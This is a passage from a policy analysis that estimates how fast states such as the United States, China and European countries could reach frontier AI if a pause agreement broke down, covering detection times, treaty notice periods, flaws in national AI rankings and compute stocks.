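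In symbols, with F for the leader's capability and B for the follower's:

**dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B) ÷ φ(0) + δ × (F − B)**

The follower's initial research speed is a, and γ is how fast its research capacity grows with compute. The φ terms represent the help researchers get from AI, which increases as the follower's models improve. Each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap until the follower catches up.

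Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts 0.058 behind. It initially gains about 0.0062 a month from diffusion and 0.0014 from its own research. The gains from diffusion shrink as the gap narrows, so closing the last part of the gap depends mostly on the follower's own research.

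Compute keeps growing during the pause, even though neither side is supposed to use it for more capable models. The later a follower cheats, the more chips it has for its own research and the faster it catches up.

| Follower, six months behind | Cheats at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| A tenth of the leader's compute, no diffusion | 11.4 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
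| Half the leader's compute, no diffusion | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| The leader's compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The row for a tenth of the leader's compute is calculated from Gan's formula, and the other rows are Gan's own results. All the rows come from an illustrative calibration.

The 12 months at the start is an input. Gan took it and the six-month lag from judgements in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, then chose the diffusion rate and the follower's research speed to match both. That post puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up because it would have less to copy.

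The model fits both figures only if the follower does very little research of its own. In the main case, the follower's research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up slightly sooner than that, even if it learned nothing from the leader. The 12-month figure could therefore be too long for a state with many chips and good researchers.

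The fall from 12 months to 5.7 depends mainly on how fast compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. By a rough calculation with Gan's other inputs, if an agreement froze the number of chips as well as the models, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months however long the pause lasted. Limits on chip production may help an agreement little in its first months, but they matter much more as it goes on.

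The model also assumes that AI speeds up research tenfold between the bottom and top of the capability scale. This has little effect on the catch-up times, since the follower covers only a small part of that scale. When Gan doubled the time a leader needs to cross the whole scale, from 18 months to 36, the catch-up time after a two-year pause rose only from 5.7 months to 5.8.

AI Futures Project calls unused chips "dry tinder" because they could allow very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. Its AI 2040 plan therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the other's compute. A simpler measure would be to make fewer chips during the pause, though governments would then give up the other uses of those chips.

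### Time to detect, decide and respond

An agreement gives its members enough warning only if:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time**

Suppose these three steps take four, two and three months (invented figures), or nine months in total. They would be complete just before State X finished its run of 10^28 operations, which takes 9.5 months, and four months before State Y finished its own. In either state, a run of 10^27 operations would finish before anyone detected it.

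During a long pause, how quickly inspectors must detect cheating depends on when it begins. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating one year into a pause can catch up in 8.6 months. A standard of detection within a year would have been fast enough at the start of the pause, but inspectors who met it by finding out after ten months would now be too late, because the follower would already be ahead.

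Delays in responding also shorten how long an agreement is worth keeping. Gan models two governments that pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Under the assumed gains and costs, both would be willing to continue until month 19 if the leader could restart its programme at once, until month 15 if restarting took one month, and until month 11 if it took two.

Being overtaken may be a less serious loss than that calculation assumes. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader after a year, but a leader that waits out the full three-year pause and then restarts still reaches the top of the scale first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can do something decisive with it, such as a cyberattack or a military operation.

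*AI breakout time* calls for a breakout time of at least a year, partly because many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. That is weak support for the figure, since governments can act quickly when they have to, as Malaysia did against Megaspeed. But a joint response to a major power would probably take much longer.

The right response also depends on the horizon. A chip embargo wouldn't delay X, because X adds no chips. If rivals imposed one on the first day of Y's breakout, Y would be left with 200,000 H100e and would need four years instead of 13 months to perform 10^28 operations, a delay of almost three years. If they imposed it six months later, Y would need 16 months, a delay of only three.

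### Notice periods

A state that openly leaves an agreement may have to give notice first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the notice periods in past treaties: three months for New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, six months for the original START treaty, and a year for the Paris Agreement and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years.

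Finke recommends a four-month withdrawal period for an AI agreement, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. Members would need to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months.

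This reasoning favors short notice because it concerns members with a good reason to leave. Members worried about a breakout would want longer notice. Four months would often be too short for them to build anything new, so they would have to respond with the chips, sites and staff they already had.

The benefit of notice also depends on what the departing state may do in the meantime. If X kept to the limits for four months and then began its run of 10^28 operations, its rivals would gain the full four months. Y could keep adding chips during the notice period and would end it with 533,000 H100e. Its run would then take 10 months instead of 13, so four months' notice would gain its rivals only about one month. Even a year's notice would gain them less than six months. An agreement could prevent this by stopping chip deliveries on the day a state gives notice, which would leave Y with a four-year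 run.

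## What public national AI rankings can and cannot show

Published country rankings are a poor substitute for these calculations. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts public AI indexes into two groups, those about development and adoption and those about governance, ethics and democratic values. A breakout estimate addresses a narrower question than either group, so much of what goes into a ranking is irrelevant to it.

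Stanford's ranking is the easiest to examine. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) scores 36 countries on 42 indicators for 2023 and lists all its weights. The latest edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extends the data to 2024.

The Global AI Index comes from Tortoise Media, a British news company. The index's 2025 edition covers 93 countries with 108 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment, according to Taiwan News. Fattorini and colleagues note that its data aren't public, so outsiders can't easily recalculate it. A third ranking, TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, orders countries by AI compute alone.

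| | Stanford score, 2024 edition | Stanford score, 2025 edition | Global AI Index rank, 2025 | TRG compute rank, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 | 78.60 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 40.17 | 36.95 | 2 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 27.21 | 16.64 | 4 | 8 |
| UAE | 22.72 | – | 10 | 2 |
| South Korea | 20.48 | 17.24 | 5 | 4 |
| India | 25.54 | 21.59 | below 16 | 6 |

India ranks third in the latest edition of Stanford's ranking, with 21.59 points, but below sixteenth in the Global AI Index. Much of this difference comes from what each publisher chose to include, but TRG's list also contains a serious counting error.

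The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, uses 69 indicators in six pillars to rate how well 195 governments can use AI to benefit the public. One pillar covers computing infrastructure the government can depend on, as Credit Libanais explains, but others cover policy and governance. Egypt, the UK, Serbia and Australia all scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, although Egypt ranked 51st overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. These results don't help in judging whether any of the four could train a frontier model.

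### What Stanford's weights reward

Stanford's tool first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

**indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)**

The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each of eight pillars, and another across the pillars. Four senior members of the team chose weights separately, and the tool uses the medians. An indicator's share of the total is its weight within its pillar multiplied by the pillar's weight.

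| Indicator, 2024 edition | Share of total | Use in a breakout estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer performance | 4.6% | Some, but most company AI clusters are missing |
| Exports of semiconductor parts | 4.6% | Little, because the category covers diodes and solar cells, not AI processors |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% | None |
| Internet speed | 3.7% | None |
| Notable AI models released | 3.7% | Good evidence of an experienced team |
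| Newly funded AI companies | 3.3% | Very little |
| Tone of social media posts about AI | 2.2% | None |
| AI workers as a share of LinkedIn members | 2.2% | Little, because it is a rate |

Publishing a national AI strategy adds 4.4 points to a country's score. In 2023, China released 15 notable models and the United States released 61. If the lowest-scoring country released none, the 15 models added 0.9 points to China's score, about a fifth of what publishing a strategy adds.

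Fattorini and colleagues weighted subjects by data quality as well as importance, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean they thought a subject unimportant. Infrastructure got 6 out of 10 partly because they had no good figures on data centres, which a breakout estimate needs most.

The scaling causes a separate problem. If the leading country doubled its computing power while every other country's stayed the same, the other countries' computing scores would roughly halve. A breakout requires a fixed amount of compute, so an analyst needs the original quantities, not the scaled scores.

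### Dropping the irrelevant indicators

Stanford's Innovation sub-index keeps 15 indicators of research, models and infrastructure from the overall index and drops those on policy, public opinion, education and the economy. For 2023, the United States scored 79.20 on the sub-index and China 53.08. Compared with the overall ranking, India rises from fourth to third and Japan from ninth to fourth, with a score of 16.96, while the UK falls from third to fifth or lower. The UK's overall rank owed a lot to its score of 60.21 for policy and public engagement, just behind that of the United States.

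The sub-index is still a poor guide to breakout. Papers, citations and patents make up about a third of the score and notable models only 8 percent, if the two remaining pillars keep their relative weights. Internet speed gets 11 percent because the tool had no semiconductor export data for 2023 and spread that indicator's weight over the others.

Counting only notable models would change the order again, putting South Korea third for 2025 with five models to the UK's one. India and the UAE don't appear in Stanford HAI's chart, but it shows only selected places.

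The choice of measure has a particularly large effect on how close China appears to the United States:

| Measure | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|
| Chinese state institute's index, 2026 | 77% |
| Stanford Innovation sub-index, 2023 data | 67% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 60% |
| Stanford overall, 2024 edition | 57% |
| Global AI Index, 2024 | 54% |
| Stanford overall, 2025 edition | 47% |
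| AI compute delivered or made since 2022, customs-based | 14% |

The first row comes from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, whose index covers 46 countries and 41 detailed indicators. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China. Compared with Stanford's latest scores, the American score is almost identical and the Chinese score is over 23 points higher.

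The institute also finds that the gap has narrowed every year, from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. In Epoch AI's ownership data, however, China's share of the world's compute is falling. Both findings can be right, because the institute attributes the narrowing partly to patents per person and open-source activity, and says China is still behind in high-performance computing. The index trend therefore has the wrong inputs for predicting China's breakout time.

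The time China needs for a fixed training run doesn't depend on how many chips the United States has, so even the 14 percent figure is not a breakout estimate.

Changing the method of combining indicators can matter as much as dropping some of them. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) recalculated national rankings with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that can allow for overlap between indicators. The resulting rankings could be "very different". The study also varied the weights and found that its own ranking was, on average, closer to the resulting rankings than the Global AI Index was. Many positions already depend on small gaps in score. In Stanford's 2025 edition, South Korea leads the UK by 0.6 points, so a small change in weights could reverse their order.

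### Missing data and changes of method

When a country has no data for an indicator, Stanford's tool gives it the median of the countries that do. Only 15 of the 36 countries had data on foundation models (large general-purpose models) for 2023. The tool gave the other 21 the median of those 15, even if some of the 21 had released no such models.

About seven of the 42 indicators had no data for China. These probably include the five based on LinkedIn, which few people in China use. Those five carry about a tenth of the total weight, so part of China's score may reflect an average country rather than China itself.

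Earlier editions handled missing data differently. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) divides by the number of indicators available for each country, so missing ones drop out. Suppose a country scores 80 on four equally weighted indicators and has no data for a fifth, whose median is 10. It would get 80 under the old rule and 66 under the new one, which substitutes the median for the missing score.

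Revisions to a ranking can also make countries appear to rise or fall. Stanford's 2024 edition ranked the UK third and India fourth for 2023, but the 2025 edition ranks them sixth and seventh for the same year, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. AI Spectrum India reports that the tool had by then cut its scored indicators from 42 to 23 and added a pillar for talent. Reports that India had jumped from seventh to third used the revised rank for 2023. In the two editions as published, India rose one place, from fourth to third.

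The other rankings also change their coverage and methods. The Global AI Index grew from 62 countries in 2023 to 83 in 2024 and added new indicators, according to SecurityInformed. It later grew to 93 countries. In 2025, Oxford Insights switched from rating how prepared governments were to use AI in public services to rating how far they can use it to benefit the public, according to ComplexDiscovery. Egypt rose 14 places that year, but some of the rise may reflect the new method.

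### Figures per head

Stanford's tool can also adjust its indicators for population. With this adjustment, Luxembourg ranked first for 2023 with 46.84 points, Singapore second with 43.72 and the United States third with 27.29.

A training run needs the same number of chips regardless of a country's population. If Luxembourg had 40,000 H100e (an invented figure), it would have more per person than the United States had at the end of 2025. But a run of 10^28 operations would take Luxembourg almost 20 years, while the whole American stock of about 15 million H100e would finish it in 19 days.

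Rates also affect rankings that appear to measure totals. Even without the population adjustment, Luxembourg is third in Stanford's Economic Competitiveness sub-index, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09, because several indicators are shares of the workforce or rates of hiring and migration. The Global AI Index deliberately combines total capacity with capacity relative to population and economy. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* attributes Singapore's third place partly to the relative measure, which it calls intensity. Singapore scored 32 and China 54 in the 2024 edition, according to Coughlin, but those scores can't mean that Singapore had more than half of China's capacity to train a frontier model.

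These figures are of some use to small countries. A minister in Singapore, for example, may reasonably want to know whether Singaporean companies are adopting AI faster than companies elsewhere.

### A list that counted unbuilt data centres

TRG Datacenters, a data centre company, listed countries' AI compute in H100 equivalents (H100e), the measure closest to what a breakout estimate needs. Its list gives the United States 39.7 million H100e, the UAE 23.1 million, and all ten listed countries together 79.3 million. But Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts the world total at 17.1 million, and the higher estimates for the end of 2025 are 20 to 22 million. The list's figure for the UAE alone exceeds all of these world totals.

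TRG took its data from 746 clusters in Epoch AI's dataset, which also includes unfinished projects. The Abu Dhabi campus planned for 2030, at 20 million H100 equivalents, would account for most of the UAE's total. The planned Reliance site, at 1.1 million, would account for nearly all of India's 1.2 million.

TRG almost certainly counted planned sites as if they were already running. The list doesn't separate the two, but TRG's other figures also point to this mistake. TRG gives the UAE about 188,000 AI chips, so each would have to equal 123 H100s to reach TRG's computing total for the country. Nvidia's 2026 chips average 3.9. The UAE's 6.4 gigawatts would also provide only 0.28 kilowatts per H100e, which would make sense for chips expected around 2030 but is well below the 0.5 to 1 kilowatt that efficient chips need today.

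TRG understates China's compute at 400,000 H100e, about a fifth of the central estimate for the end of 2025, because the dataset misses many Chinese systems. Combined with the overstated UAE figure, this puts the UAE's compute at 58 times China's.

Removing the Abu Dhabi and Reliance sites would move the UAE from second to fourth and India from sixth to eighth, but other errors would remain. Saudi Arabia's total works out to 133 H100 equivalents per chip. TRG also describes both China and India as having the third-most chips, although it gives China 629,000 and India 493,000.

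With 23.1 million H100e, the UAE could complete a run of 10^28 operations in less than two weeks. If it had 188,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's 2026 average, the same run would take about 13 months. A government that trusted the list's higher figure might conclude that it had no time to respond to a breakout when it had about a year.

### Where rankings are useful

Rankings are more useful for other purposes. A government that wants its tax office or hospitals to use AI can learn from the Oxford Insights index, because successful adoption depends heavily on rules, data and skills. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* identifies these as the main differences between countries. Investors may care about the number of new companies and the hiring rate. Users of Stanford's tool can change the weights to suit their question.

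Some of the data behind the scores also help in estimating how fast a state could reach frontier AI. The 2026 AI Index puts the world total for AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. TRG's figures for just ten countries add up to 35.2 gigawatts, so a comparison with the world total would also have revealed TRG's error. The Chinese institute reports that data centres account for about 0.72 percent of China's generating capacity, which supports the view that chips limit China more than electricity does.

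The institute also finds that leading Chinese models achieve 30.4 percent more "intelligence" per unit of training compute than American ones. But each further gain in capability usually takes a larger increase in compute, so this ratio tends to favour smaller training runs. It doesn't show that a Chinese developer could match the best American model with 30 percent less compute.

### Questions to ask of a ranking

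1. Can you get the original quantities? If only scaled scores are available, the ranking can't supply a chip count or a training time.
2. How much of the score comes from chips, trained models and experienced teams? Recalculate with those indicators alone if the weights and data are public.
3. Does any figure include sites that haven't opened? Add up the countries and compare the sum with a separate estimate of the world total. Dividing compute by the number of chips, and power by compute, can reveal the same error.
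4. Are the figures national totals or rates? Check each indicator, because a ranking without a per-head adjustment can still contain rates.
5. What happens when data are missing? A blank could become a zero, a median or nothing at all, and each gives a different score.
6. Has the method changed since the previous edition? Compare years only within one edition, using its revised figures for earlier years.
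7. Who can switch the chips off? A total for chips on a country's soil still needs a discount for foreign control.

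## The United States and China

The earlier counts are good enough to make a full estimate for the two leading states, the United States and China. The estimate assumes an open breakout at the end of 2026 and a training run of 10^28 operations, about twenty times the size of Grok 4's.

The estimate starts from the stocks at the end of 2025, about 15 million H100e in the United States and 1.9 million in China. Three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output adds 17 million to the American stock. Google's TPUs add perhaps 6 million more, assuming Broadcom shipped as many in every quarter as in the third and 75 percent of them stayed in the country. Chinese chipmakers add about 1.1 million to China's stock. Some of these chips are not yet installed, so the estimate subtracts a quarter of the American total and four months of Chinese production. It then assumes that 10, 31 or 66 percent of the installed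 chips are available for a single run, the same shares as in the earlier pooling example.

| End of 2026 | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered (H100e) | 38 million (29–50) | 3.0 million (2.4–4.1) | Modelled |
| Chips installed | 28 million (22–37) | 2.6 million (2.0–3.7) | Modelled |
| Usable in one run | 8.8 million (2.3–24) | 0.8 million (0.2–2.4) | Invented shares |
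| Yearly additions | 23 million (17–35) | 1.1 million (0.5–2.1) | Modelled |
| Power for installed chips | 14–28 GW | 3.5–5.5 GW | Modelled |
| Delay to prepare the team | 0–3 months | 0–12 months | Judgement |
| Lag of best public models | None | 4–8 months | Estimated from released models |
| **Time for 10^28 operations** | **33 days (12–125 days)** | **12 months (4 months–3.8 years)** | Illustration |

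The last row uses only chips already installed and leaves out preparation. In the central case, the United States is about eleven times as fast. But China's fastest case and America's slowest both come to about four months, so how well a government gathers its chips can matter as much as how many it has. Assuming that both governments could gather the same shares of their chips is a simplification, because Beijing can direct companies more easily than Washington but would have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips.

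### What holds the United States back

The next table changes one thing at a time to find which input limits the United States. Its first row assumes that new chips join the run as they arrive, which the 33-day figure does not.

| Change to the central case | 10^28 operations | 10^29 operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 days | 8.4 months |
| 10 percent more chips at the start | 29 days | 7.9 months |
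| Power for only half the new chips | 32 days | 9.3 months |
| No new chips at all | 33 days | 10.8 months |
| No power to pool companies' chips | 4.5 months | 27 months |

The last row covers the case in which the government has to work with one developer. If OpenAI still has about 12 percent of the world's running chips, as it did at the end of 2025, it has 4.7 million, of which 1.8 million could be used in a single run.

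The ability to direct private companies therefore matters most for both targets. It saves about three and a half months on the smaller run, so if the companies could delay the orders in court for longer than that, hiring the largest developer would be faster. The pooled run takes only a month, so adapting and testing the software could easily take longer than the training.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the year's construction of AI computing capacity. Companies that want to keep growing need more chips every year, but a state with a fixed target may already have enough. Over a month, electricity matters even less than chip production, because the installed chips already have power. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026) describes an "electron gap" in China's favour,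 but that gap would take several years to start slowing an American breakout.

Foreign fabrication also matters for larger targets. A run of 10^30 operations would take 3.6 years in the central case and nine years if no new chips arrived, about as long as one developer would take alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that fighting over Taiwan would put America's AI industry at risk. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but only one of the six it planned was operating in early 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

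### Which country is more exposed to a supply shock

In a study published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and models a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling.

Such tables can reveal suppliers that trade statistics miss. Suppose an American server maker buys 5 percent of its inputs directly from Taiwan and 40 percent from Malaysia, and the Malaysian suppliers buy 30 percent of theirs from Taiwan. The server maker's dependence on Taiwan is then 5 percent plus 40 percent of 30 percent, or 17 percent in total. If a table A holds every industry's direct purchases per dollar of output, the general formula is:

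**total dependence = A + A² + A³ + …**

Each further term adds one more layer of suppliers. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) uses global input-output data to show that American reliance on foreign suppliers, especially those in China, is much larger than conventional trade data suggest.

The method has limits for studying AI. Input-output tables record dollar values, usually for broad product groups, so an AI accelerator and the chip in a washing machine can end up in the same row. The tables cover purchases in a past year, and the standard calculation assumes that buyers can't switch suppliers or draw on stockpiles. Part of China's high exposure probably comes from assembling the world's phones and laptops. The ratio of 2.7 is useful for judging economic damage, but it can't be converted into a number of AI chips lost or months of delay.

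If Taiwan's factories stopped, the supply of new AI chips might fall more in the United States than in China. The United States would lose most of its 23 million H100e a year, while much of Huawei's production would continue. Even so, China would not overtake the United States quickly. If the American stock stayed at 38 million H100e, China would need about 32 years to match it at 1.1 million a year, or two or three years at the 12 to 18 million a year that Huawei reaches in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030.

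A decoupling could hurt American production too. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers originate in China, which also has some 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Even a small share can matter, because a shortage of one material can stop a factory. Estimating how long a factory could run on existing stocks would require data on chipmakers' inventories, which an input-output table doesn't include.

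### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing power in operation equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts, and three of them showed signs of operation, such as moving fans. Cottier and Bye then inferred from Huawei's sales figures, allowing four months for installation, that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

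At the usual 40 percent of rated speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months at Horinger and 13 days at Colossus 2. A run of 10^28 operations would take almost ten years at Horinger and nine months at Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China probably can't carry out a run of 10^28 operations at any one site. Horinger won't be able to support one soon either, since Epoch AI projects that it will have only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

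China could still complete the run by linking sites. Three sites like Horinger would need a little over three years, and the 0.8 million H100e in the central estimate would need about one year. The 7 percent figure doesn't measure China's total compute relative to that of the United States. Horinger and Colossus 2 each have about 3 percent of the chips in their country. By this rough measure, China doesn't spread its chips any more thinly than the United States does, and its largest sites are small mainly because it has fewer chips.

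### How far apart the best models are

The gap between the two countries' models looks much smaller, though its size depends heavily on the test.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). One Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, led a global ranking in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks by itself. By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

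Mozilla estimates that Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The September 2026 essay on an AI pause put the lag of the best open models at six to eight months.

A British-American study of cyberattack ability found a far larger gap. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). For an agreement that forbids dangerous cyber capability, this result is more relevant than a general average.

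Small percentage gaps can also mislead because scores have a ceiling. If hypothetical American and Chinese models scored 95 and 89 out of 100, the gap would be about 6 percent, but the Chinese model would fail more than twice as often.

Even so, Chinese and American models are closer than the chip counts suggest. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer four to eight months behind needs only 1.7 to 2.9 times less compute than the leader for its training runs, if its methods are equally good. China has about a tenth as many installed chips as the United States, but American chips are divided among several leading developers and many other customers. One Chinese developer can therefore stay much closer to one American developer than the national totals imply. Chinese developers also learn from published methods and from the outputs of American models,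 and Bloomberg Intelligence says they use a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year while remaining far behind in total compute. Judging by the gap of 10 to 15 percent that followed, the prediction about models was premature. It is still right to distinguish model performance from total compute, because total compute determines how many experiments a country can run and how many copies of a model it can use, which benchmark scores don't measure.

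All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but American developers have stronger models that they haven't released. If the best of these is six months ahead of the best public model, a public lag of four months means an actual lag of ten months if Chinese developers release everything at once, or seven if they hold back their own best models for three months. These assumptions are invented, but they show why an analyst can't take the public lag as the starting point.

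The problem is worse for estimating the American breakout time. If an unreleased American model has already reached the forbidden level, the breakout time is zero and the 33-day training run is irrelevant. An agreement would have to settle what happens to such models, and a breakout estimate would need inspectors' results or evidence from inside the companies.

### Three cases

China's options depend on the chips it can get before and during a breakout. The H200 rows cover cases in which the chips arrive before the breakout. China keeps adding 500,000 H100e a year in every case except the first.

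| Case | United States, 10^28 | China, 10^28 | China, 10^29 | China's binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's stock only | 33 days | 11.7 months | 9.7 years | Chips usable in one run |
| Trade cut off | 32 days | 10.7 months | 6.1 years | Usable chips, then memory |
| One million H200s sold first | 32 days | 8.0 months | 5.2 years | Usable chips |
| Three million H200s sold first | 32 days | 5.3 months | 3.9 years | Usable chips or preparation |

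In all of these cases, the binding input for the United States on the smaller run is its power to pool chips.

With only today's stock of chips, China's result depends on how many installed chips it can join together, and spare electricity doesn't help. Chinese demand also suggests that chips are the constraint. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese buyers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

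If trade were cut off, losing foreign memory and other imports would delay the smaller run by less than a month and the larger one by about 16 months, compared with adding 1.1 million H100e a year. Over several years, memory therefore becomes the most important input to monitor.

Estimates of how far the United States would pull ahead vary. Institute for Progress calculated that with no American chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. The figures used here give 21 times if all of China's current production is counted and 46 times if only chips with Chinese memory are. David Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At 2.5 H100e each, that is at most 400,000 H100e, less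 than half of Epoch AI's figure. The difference is too large to ignore, though part of it may come from how each organisation converts chips with different memory and precision.

**H200 sales at scale.** The same disagreement affects estimates of how much imports would add to China's computing power. Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the January rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, about four times what China could make that year. By Epoch AI's numbers, a million H200s would only match a year of Chinese production. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that maximum sales would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. If that maximum is also a million chips, the baseline is about 400,000 H100e, far below the 3 million in the table above.

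A million H200s could still be more useful than a million average Chinese chips, since H200s are identical to one another and run Nvidia's software. If China put all of them into the run, rather than the usual 31 percent, 10^28 operations would take about five months instead of eight. IAPS also shows the effect of concentrating chips, finding that 280,000 H200s would have put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2 as of March 2026. Matching Colossus 2's present size would take about 1.1 million.

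With three million H200s, the training run takes just over five months, while preparing the team could take up to a year, so more chips might save less time than better preparation. Beijing has been the main obstacle to importing H200s.

China may not want to attempt any of this. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). If so, a breakout is less likely, but a government can change its aims much faster than it can expand its stock of chips.

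### Whether China overtakes after 2030

One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030 and has a serious chance of overtaking it in frontier capability too. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) gives a broader reason to take China's prospects seriously. China has a protected home market and vast production capacity, and Rhodium doubts that the United States can match this scale without allies.

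The case against China catching up is strongest for the years up to 2030. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind in both chip performance and compute production, because Nvidia will keep improving too. In January, Chinese executives were also cautious about the country's prospects, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

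Some versions of this argument overstate Nvidia's lead. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Such an increase is extremely unlikely, but the comparison no longer fits newer estimates. A hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, almost four times what Nvidia makes this year.

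Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models the ratio between the American stock of compute and the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rentals through American companies | Weak growth | 7 | 5 |
| Looser | Strong growth | 7 | 3 |
| Strictly enforced controls | Weak growth | 12 | 17 |
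| Strictly enforced controls | Strong growth | 12 | 5 |

China is still behind the United States in 2030 in all four scenarios. If each trend continued, the two countries would be level under strong growth around 2034 with looser controls and around 2035 or 2036 with strict controls. Under weak growth, they would be level around 2044 with looser controls and never with strict controls. These dates are crude extrapolations, but they suggest that Chinese chip production matters more to the long-term result than American policy does.

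Rhodium expects Washington to end up somewhere between the two policies. It also notes that some people think AI that builds its own successors will give the first country to develop it a decisive lead, while others expect the effects to be gradual. If the first group is right, chips that China makes in 2034 may come too late to matter.

If China had 20 million H100e installed in the early 2030s and could use the same share of them, 31 percent, it could finish 10^28 operations in about 47 days, even without overtaking the United States.

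## European states

How fast Europe could reach frontier AI depends mostly on which governments take part. With the chips it controls now, France would need almost ten years for the run of 10^28 operations that the United States could finish in about a month. A pooled European effort with American cooperation might need under two years, plus the time governments took to agree. These estimates again assume an open breakout at the end of 2026.

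### The stock and its owners

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute, measured by power capacity, at about 5 percent. The share rises to 8 percent in 2028 and falls back to just above 5 percent in 2031. The forecast adds up known and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts, which total about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031. It assumes that most announced projects go ahead and that European policy stays about as ambitious as it is now. It also assumes that shortages, mainly of lithography machines, slow the world's compute growth from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold. The forecast could be too high or too low, because some announced sites will never open and some plans are still secret.

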